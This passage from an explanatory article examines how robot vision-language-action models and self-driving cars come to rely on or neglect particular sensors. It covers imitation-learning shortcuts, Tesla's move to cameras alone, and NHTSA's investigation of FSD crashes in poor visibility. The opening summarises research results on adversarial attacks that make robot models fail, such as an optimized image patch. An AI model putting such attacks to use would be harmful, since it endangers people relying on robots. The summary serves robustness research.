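| Optimized patch on the robot arm | Image | 100% |
| Disrupted match between words and picture | Both | 96% to 100% |

The joint attack did better than most single-input attacks, but it could not beat the patch on the arm, which already made every task fail. Yan and colleagues don't report what each half of the joint attack achieves alone. They report its results for pairs of different LIBERO task families. If these pairs combine an instruction from one family with a scene from another, some tasks may have been impossible for any robot.

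The table also omits the failure rate without an attack. In Fei and colleagues' tests, OpenVLA failed 23.5% of LIBERO tasks under normal conditions, so part of the 48% failure rate under Gaussian noise is probably not due to the noise. All these attacks were simulated.

An instruction can be a weak point even for a model that hardly uses it. When Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT blank instructions, its success rate on one family of tasks stayed about the same. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, it usually went for the original one. Yet in Chen and colleagues' tests, adding one distracting clause to the instruction reduced the same model's success rate to 0.5%, while pi-0.5's was still 69.0%. Similarly, the camera in some LiDAR-led car detectors contributed little to normal detections but could still ruin them.

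### Why training lets a model neglect an input

OpenVLA-OFT could do without some instructions because the scene alone often showed which task to perform. *APT* (2026) expresses this with entropy, a measure of uncertainty written $H$:

$$0\le H(a\mid v)-H(a\mid v,\ell)\le H(\ell\mid v)\le\epsilon.$$

Here $a$ is the movement, $v$ the image and $\ell$ the instruction. If the image nearly always reveals the instruction, $\epsilon$ is small and the instruction can add almost no information about the movement beyond what the image provides. A model that ignores the instruction then has a training loss at most $\epsilon$ higher than one that uses it, so training only weakly favors using it.

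A model can also learn to ignore camera images when another input predicts the movement well. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019) identifies the general problem, in which a model learns to act on something that accompanies the demonstrator's decisions but doesn't cause them. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) describes a common form, in which a model that receives past observations learns to repeat its previous action.

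Suppose that in every demonstration the arm waits for 50 steps until a light turns on, then moves for 50 steps. A model that repeats the previous step's action is right on 98 of the 99 steps after the first, but on a real robot it would never start moving. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, describe the same combination of low training error and poor performance once the model is in control.

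### Joint readings that replaced the camera

Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2025) showed this effect on a real arm in *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?* They trained pi-zero to put a pen in a holder on a table 80 centimeters high, then changed the table's height. The results table lists successes in 30 attempts.

| Model's inputs | 80 cm | 72 cm | 90 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images and body readings | 30 | 0 | 0 |
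| The same, with the height reading corrected by hand | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| The same, trained with random errors in the height reading | 30 | 24 | 11 |
| Images only | 30 | 30 | 17 |
| Images only, with two wide-angle cameras on the wrist | 30 | 30 | 29 |

The manual correction is the strongest evidence that the body readings caused the failure. When the researchers shifted the reported height to match the new table, the model succeeded every time, although the table was still at the new height. The model had evidently learned to tie its movements to the gripper's absolute height instead of using the camera to find the pen.

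Adding noise to the height reading during training made the reading less useful, so the robot relied more on the camera. Kim and Ghosh's linear model predicts this shift, since training with noise on one sensor moves weight to the others. The shift helped in Zhao and colleagues' case because the camera was the input that still worked when the table moved.

Across three tasks of picking up and placing objects, removing the body readings raised average success at new table heights from 0% to 85%. In tests that moved the targets or the robot's arms sideways, including folding a shirt and fetching a bottle from a refrigerator, it raised average success from 6% to 64%. But the comparison favored the image-only models, because the researchers deliberately kept the table height fixed and the objects within a narrow area during training. More varied demonstrations helped little. After training on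 data from ten heights between 75 and 84 centimeters, models with body readings still succeeded only 11.7% of the time at 72 and 90 centimeters.

The image-only models worked only with commands relative to the gripper's current position, such as "two centimeters down." With the three other command formats tested, they never succeeded at new heights or positions. Image-only models could also need retraining when the background changed, and a two-armed robot sometimes moved the arm it didn't need.

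Besides body readings and past movements, models can use visual cues and familiar instructions as shortcuts. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) describes models that follow a visual cue associated with one task when the instruction calls for another. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) reports the reverse, in which a familiar instruction sends the arm to an object's usual place after the object has moved. Changing how the model processed its inputs, without retraining it, raised success on one set of moved objects from 16.6% to 40.8%, so the model already had some of the necessary skill.

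### When the arm needs its joint readings

Removing body readings can also sharply reduce success. *Let It Be Simple* (2026) reports that a model without them succeeded on 18.2% of LIBERO's object tasks and 2.0% of its long tasks, compared with 99.6% and 85.2% for the model that had them. Zhao and colleagues found almost no difference on LIBERO, with average success of 93.8% with body readings and 94.5% without. The models differ in design, and neither study tests which difference explains the conflicting results.

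The model without body readings matched recorded demonstrations as accurately as the full model, but failed when it had to control the arm itself. The researchers restarted both models from scenes just before that model's failed grasps. The full model completed 94.4% of these tasks, and the model without body readings completed only 5.6%. The readings therefore helped the model control the arm, which an accuracy test on recordings would not have shown.

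Chen and colleagues' benchmark shows how much models vary. The table gives success rates for five of the seven models.

| Model | 10% of body readings missing | All body readings missing | Large errors in gripper position and angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 61.0% | 6.5% | 11.5% |
| TBD-VLA | 68.0% | 0.5% | 32.5% |
| Pi-0.5 | 69.5% | 70.5% | 31.0% |
| GR00T-N1.7 | 59.5% | 64.5% | 16.5% |
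| UniVLA | 51.5% | 55.0% | 11.0% |

Pi-0.5, GR00T-N1.7 and UniVLA did no worse with all the readings missing than with a tenth of them missing, yet false readings harmed them badly. A plausible but wrong position may be worse than none, as Fan and colleagues found with late camera images in cars. But if the models ignored their body readings entirely, errors in those readings would not affect them, so the noise may have reached another part of the control software, such as the step that turns the model's output into commands. Chen and colleagues did not distinguish between these explanations.

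### A camera that helps and a camera that harms

Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT without its wrist camera, which gives one of the closest comparisons of a robot with and without an extra sensor.

| Change to the scene or images | Fixed camera only | Fixed and wrist cameras |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.3% | 97.1% |
| Fixed camera moved | 16.8% | 59.7% |
| Different lighting | 68.2% | 85.8% |
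| Blur, fog or distortion | 51.4% | 76.7% |
| Arm starts in an unfamiliar pose | 43.7% | 37.2% |

The wrist camera made little difference under normal conditions but helped a lot when the fixed camera moved or the images were degraded. Part of this advantage came from the test's design, because moving the fixed camera left the wrist view unchanged. The wrist camera didn't help when the arm started in an unfamiliar pose, which also changes the wrist view.

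In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, the fixed overhead camera was the harmful one. With two wide-angle wrist cameras and a table 100 centimeters high, the image-only model failed every trial when it also used the overhead camera and succeeded in every trial without it. Raising the table changed the overhead view, but the wrist cameras rose with the gripper, so their view of the pen stayed much as it had been in training. An extra camera is therefore most useful when its view stays close to the training view in conditions that disrupt the other cameras' views.

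Newer models perform much better under some of these changes. In Fei and colleagues' tests, pi-zero's success rate fell from 94.2% to 6.6% when the arm started in an unfamiliar pose. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 96.2% success on the same kind of test in the LIBERO-Plus benchmark, and 87.8% across all seven kinds of change. Moved cameras and large rearrangements of the objects remain harder for the model.

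## Tesla's removal of radar and the federal investigation of its cameras

Fei and colleagues trained the same model without a robot arm's second camera to measure what that camera contributed. Tesla made a comparable change to cars on public roads when it stopped using radar and relied on cameras alone. US regulators later investigated crashes in glare, fog and dust. These failures occurred under natural noise, without an attacker.

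### From radar to cameras alone

Tesla stopped fitting front radar to new Model 3 and Model Y cars in May 2021, and to the Model S and Model X in 2022. According to Electrek's *Elon Musk is lying about Tesla’s self-driving* (2025), Tesla's engineers reportedly tried to persuade Elon Musk to keep radar, but he overruled them.

The change affected Full Self-Driving (FSD), which steers, brakes and accelerates but needs a driver to supervise it. Through a software update, Tesla added a "degradation detection" system that is supposed to detect when visibility is too poor for the cameras and warn the driver. Safety in fog therefore depends on the software detecting the problem and on the driver taking over in time.

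On November 28, 2023, a Tesla using FSD hit and killed a pedestrian. Tesla filed a crash report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, on June 27, 2024, and began developing an update to the detection system the next day.

NHTSA opened an investigation of about 2.4 million vehicles on October 17, 2024. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust, including the fatal one and another that injured someone. On March 18, 2026, NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, the last stage before the agency closes a case or seeks a recall. By then it had identified nine crashes, and the investigation covered about 3.2 million vehicles, a count of cars with FSD whether or not they had failed.

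The alleged defect was also narrowed. In 2024, it was a failure to react appropriately to poor visibility, which became, in 2026, a failure to detect that the system's performance had degraded and to warn the driver. The 2026 definition allows Tesla's cameras to lose view of the road in thick fog, as a driver would, provided the car recognizes the loss and warns the driver.

### Late warnings and lost vehicles

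In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD failed to recognize common conditions that impaired its cameras, or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed additional crashes in similar conditions. In each, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). The agency was also analyzing six more recent incidents that might be related.

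Tesla estimated that its update, if installed, might have affected three of the nine crashes, though not necessarily prevented them. By that estimate, the update probably would not have changed the other six. NHTSA didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it. The agency's concerns covered both the original detection system and the updated one.

The true number of crashes may be higher, because limitations in Tesla's data and labeling kept it from identifying crashes consistently. Calculating a crash rate from the nine crashes would also require the distance driven in similar conditions. NHTSA later asked Tesla for monthly mileage in each driving mode, but not for mileage by weather, so even a complete answer wouldn't show how often FSD crashes in fog.

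### The "Radar Saves Us" document

On July 2, 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests for information. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asked for internal communications, test records and safety assessments related to "Radar Saves Us," a document Tesla had submitted earlier in the investigation. NHTSA considered the document relevant to changes in the detection system and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of using only cameras.

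The document is not public. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* argues that it almost certainly contains evidence that radar detects hazards cameras miss. The document's title makes that a reasonable guess but doesn't show how many cases Tesla examined, which radar it used or whether the cases resembled the nine crashes.

NHTSA also asked about "direct photon-count" processing, which Tesla had described on an April 2025 earnings call as a breakthrough that eliminated the effect of glare on its cameras. The agency requested a technical description, test results, a list of the cars that use it, and an assessment of whether it would have helped in each crash.

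If the name is accurate, the network works from the sensor's raw light measurements instead of a processed image. That could preserve detail that processing usually discards in very bright or very dark areas. It could not recover detail from a pixel that has reached its maximum reading, and in dense fog very little of the light from a distant car reaches the camera directly.

NHTSA also asked why, in 2024, Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. It asked whether Tesla's efforts to reduce unnecessary braking in poor visibility had made the system miss more real hazards. It also listed 15 public statements about FSD, including Musk's claim that it "can operate in all conditions," and asked whether each is accurate.

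Tesla's response was due on August 12, 2026. As of early December, Tesla appears not to have issued a recall or replied publicly, and the case appears to remain open. A timeline in Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), published after a crash in October, lists the March upgrade as the latest step in this investigation.

Tesla started commercial service in Austin on September 3, 2026 with the Cybercab, which has no permanent steering wheel or pedals, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). NHTSA opened a separate inquiry into how Tesla had certified the vehicle. UA.News' *Tesla seeks confidentiality for NHTSA Cybercab safety response* reports that Tesla's guide for emergency crews lists moderate rain, fog and snow among the Cybercab's operating conditions. Because the car can't hand control to a driver, it has to recognize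 when its cameras are impaired and reach a safe stop by itself. The FSD crashes don't show how well it can do this, because the vehicle and its software may differ from those in the investigation.

### Musk's argument and Waymo's reply

In the August 2025 post quoted earlier, Musk asked which sensor wins when sensors disagree. He also wrote that LiDAR and radar "reduce safety due to sensor contention" and that Tesla had turned off its radars to make its cars safer.

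Musk had made a narrower argument in private messages to Electrek's editor in May 2021. He wrote that cameras had become so good that radar lowered the signal-to-noise ratio, but also that "vision with high-resolution radar would be better than pure vision." Musk said no such radar existed, although the editor, a critic of Tesla's camera-only approach, pointed to some that did. The 2021 argument was about the quality of the available radar, so it doesn't support a general claim that a second kind of sensor makes a car less safe.

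Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, made the opposing case in a talk in August 2026. Dolgov accepted that people drive using only their eyes, and that cameras alone are reasonable for a driver-assistance product or for roughly matching human performance. CleanTechnica's *Waymo CEO* (2026) also quotes Dolgov saying that more sensors add complexity. But Dolgov argued that with weak sensing, safety stops improving before a car becomes much safer than a human driver.

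Dolgov said the different sensors are "not backups to each other" and together give a far better view than any one of them, according to Slashdot's *Waymo CEO Explains Why Camera-Only Self-Driving Falls Short*. But he also gave the example of a leaf blocking a camera, in which the other sensors do act as backups. Waymo (2026) also calls the combined view "redundant."

Both descriptions can be right, depending on the task. Two sensors can back each other up or disagree only when they detect the same thing. Cameras and radar can both detect a car ahead, so each can make up for the other's failure, but they can also disagree. Only the camera can read the color of a traffic light, so radar can neither replace it nor contradict it there.

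Waymo's published evidence for its sensors is limited. The company told Axios that visibility was far better with cameras, LiDAR and radar together than with one or more removed. If Waymo removed the extra sensors from a model trained to use all three, the comparison could exaggerate their value, because such a model can come to depend on them, as CRN did on radar. *Waymo experimenting with a generative AI frontier model* (Mathews, 2025) describes videos in which Waymo's LiDAR detected pedestrians before its cameras did. Waymo chose those examples, so they don't establish how often this happens.

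### Which sensor wins depends on the rule

Suppose that a camera misses 1% of the cars ahead in clear weather and gives a false alarm on 0.1% of empty stretches of road. A crude radar misses 10% and gives false alarms on 5%. In fog, the camera misses 60% and the radar still misses 10%. If the sensors' errors are independent, a car that brakes when either sensor reports an obstacle has the following rates of misses and false alarms:

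$$m=m_Cm_R,\qquad f=f_C+f_R-f_Cf_R,$$

where $m_C$ and $m_R$ are the miss rates of the camera and radar, and $f_C$ and $f_R$ are their false-alarm rates. If the car brakes only when both sensors report an obstacle, the formulas swap, and $m=m_C+m_R-m_Cm_R$ while $f=f_Cf_R$.

| Rule | Missed in clear weather | False alarms in clear weather | Missed in fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera alone | 1% | 0.1% | 60% |
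| Brake if either sensor reports an obstacle | 0.1% | 5.1% | 6% |
| Brake only if both do | 10.9% | 0.005% | 64% |

Adding radar under the first fusion rule multiplies false alarms by about 50, which supports Musk's complaint, but it cuts the number of cars missed in fog by a factor of ten. Under the second rule, adding radar makes the car miss more obstacles in any weather. A better rule might rely on the camera in clear weather and give radar more influence in fog, but the car would need to detect fog.

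Adding radar can lower the performance of the system that engineers actually build, even though it can't lower the best performance that a well-designed system could reach, because a designer can always give radar no influence. Fan and colleagues' tests with late camera images show that contention can be a serious problem in a trained network, but that suitable training can largely remove it.

Amir Husain, an AI entrepreneur quoted by Electrek, objects that fusion combines two sensors into a better estimate than either could produce alone, rather than choosing between them. This is true of the position filters described earlier, but it helps less when the camera shows an empty road and the radar detects a stopped truck. Software can combine the two probabilities, but the car still has to brake or keep going, and the designers have to decide which mistake is worse.

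Tesla's record is a weak test of Musk's argument. If radar had been a major cause of false braking, removing it should have reduced the problem. Instead, in February 2022, NHTSA began investigating complaints that 2021 and 2022 Model 3 and Model Y cars slowed suddenly with nothing ahead, often on sunny roads with shadows. The cars typically lost 10 to 20 miles per hour within one to three seconds. When NHTSA closed the case in June 2026, it noted in *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) that Tesla's complaint and field data "exhibited some behavior that aligned with the transition" to cameras alone. That wording is vague, and NHTSA found that complaints also rose with publicity.

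In early 2022, Tesla released software updates aimed at false braking. Reports of the problem later fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026, and NHTSA found no collisions. Camera-only cars can therefore probably avoid most false braking. The complaint figures don't show whether Tesla reduced false braking partly by making the software slower to react to real obstacles.

### How a camera can miss its own failure

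In the earlier example, where the fog has a density of 0.03 per meter, an object keeps 74% of its contrast at 10 meters but only 5% at 100 meters. Lane markings near the car still look fairly clear, while a vehicle far ahead has almost disappeared. The network may therefore receive an image much like one of an empty road.

Suppose that there is a vehicle ahead 20% of the time, and that the camera misses it as often as in the example above. If the camera reports nothing, the probability that a vehicle is there anyway is about

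$$\frac{0.2\times0.01}{0.2\times0.01+0.8}=0.25\%\ \text{in clear weather,}\qquad \frac{0.2\times0.6}{0.2\times0.6+0.8}=13\%\ \text{in fog.}$$

The same report of an empty road is about 50 times less trustworthy in fog. A camera-only system has to rely largely on the fog-degraded images to work out which figure applies.

Camera images do contain some clues that visibility is poor. Washed-out colors can indicate fog, and large areas of pure white can indicate glare. Comparing several cameras can reveal dirt on one lens, though fog affects them all. Comparing frames over time also helps, because a vehicle that was ahead a moment ago can't vanish. In some of the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD had detected a vehicle and then lost track of it, which software could treat as a warning sign.

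The warning also has to come early. A car traveling at 30 meters per second (67 miles per hour) covers 45 meters if the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react. Braking at 7 meters per second squared takes another 64 meters, bringing the total to 109 meters. If the cameras can detect a stopped vehicle only within 50 meters, a warning triggered by that detection comes too late. The system has to detect the reduced visibility and act before any obstacle appears. With the same reaction time and braking, the car would have to slow to about 18 meters per second (40 miles per hour) to stop within 50 meters.

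A system that reacts to the obstacle instead of the reduced visibility would probably alert the driver immediately before a crash. But Tesla has not publicly explained how its system decides when to alert the driver, and NHTSA has asked for the algorithm.

Making the detector more sensitive also produces more false alarms. If visibility is dangerously poor during 1% of driving, and the detector catches 90% of those periods but raises false alarms in 5% of the rest, only about 15% of its alerts are correct. Drivers might learn to ignore them. That could be a reason to make the alerts less intrusive, though drivers would then be more likely to miss the correct ones. NHTSA asked for the detector's counts of correct and false alarms, which would show how Tesla balanced the two.

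Radar would give the car a separate way to measure lost visibility. If radar keeps tracking moving vehicles 100 meters away while the camera detects only those within 50, the camera's range has probably shrunk. A single mismatch could be a false radar echo, but repeated mismatches with several moving vehicles would be harder to explain that way.

This check works only if the software keeps the two sensors' detections separate long enough to compare them. Carscoops (2026) reports that each type of sensor on a Waymo car has its own processing system before fusion, which would make the comparison possible. The check would fail with the camera-radar detectors that filter radar points by what the image shows. LiDAR would be a less reliable check than radar in fog, because fog weakens LiDAR's signal too.

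### Why crash rates can't settle the dispute

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the areas where it operates. The table gives the number of crashes per million miles.

| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
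| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

The last row is based on only about three Waymo crashes, compared with 58 expected from human drivers, but the difference is too large to be due to chance. A study by the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), supports the overall result. It reports 81% fewer injury crashes over about 50 million driverless miles. The researchers used their own method to decide which crashes to count, but relied on Waymo for the mileage.

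These results are good evidence that Waymo's cars are safer than the average human driver on the same kinds of streets, but they don't show how much of the benefit comes from LiDAR and radar. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports that some critics argue the comparison mainly shows the value of automatic emergency braking, because it sets new cars against a human fleet that includes old cars and distracted drivers. The comparison also excludes freeways, and it doesn't test the sensors in snow because Waymo's cities get little of it.

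A comparison with Tesla would have to account for where the cars drive. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, so two equally good systems could have very different crash rates if one drove mostly in San Francisco and the other mostly in Phoenix. IIHS points out that companies don't have to report how many miles their automated cars drive. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, but the other companies in the study did not, so the researchers couldn't calculate their crash rates.

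Supervision makes the comparison even harder. A driver using FSD can correct a mistake before it causes a crash, which makes the software look safer than it is. The driver can also become inattentive because the software usually works well. Neither happens in Waymo's driverless cars. The two companies also use different maps, software and training data, so even a fair comparison of their crash rates would not isolate the effect of the sensors. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard engineering, told Mathews that Waymo's system could not be compared statistically with another because the companies lacked comparable safety measures.

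A comparison of Teslas with and without radar would be more informative. In its July letter, NHTSA asked for any tests in poor visibility from before and after the 2021 change, and for comparisons between different versions or configurations of the system. Such tests could provide that comparison, although Tesla's software was changing at the same time. They would also provide little evidence about today's high-resolution radars, which Musk had said would be better than cameras alone.
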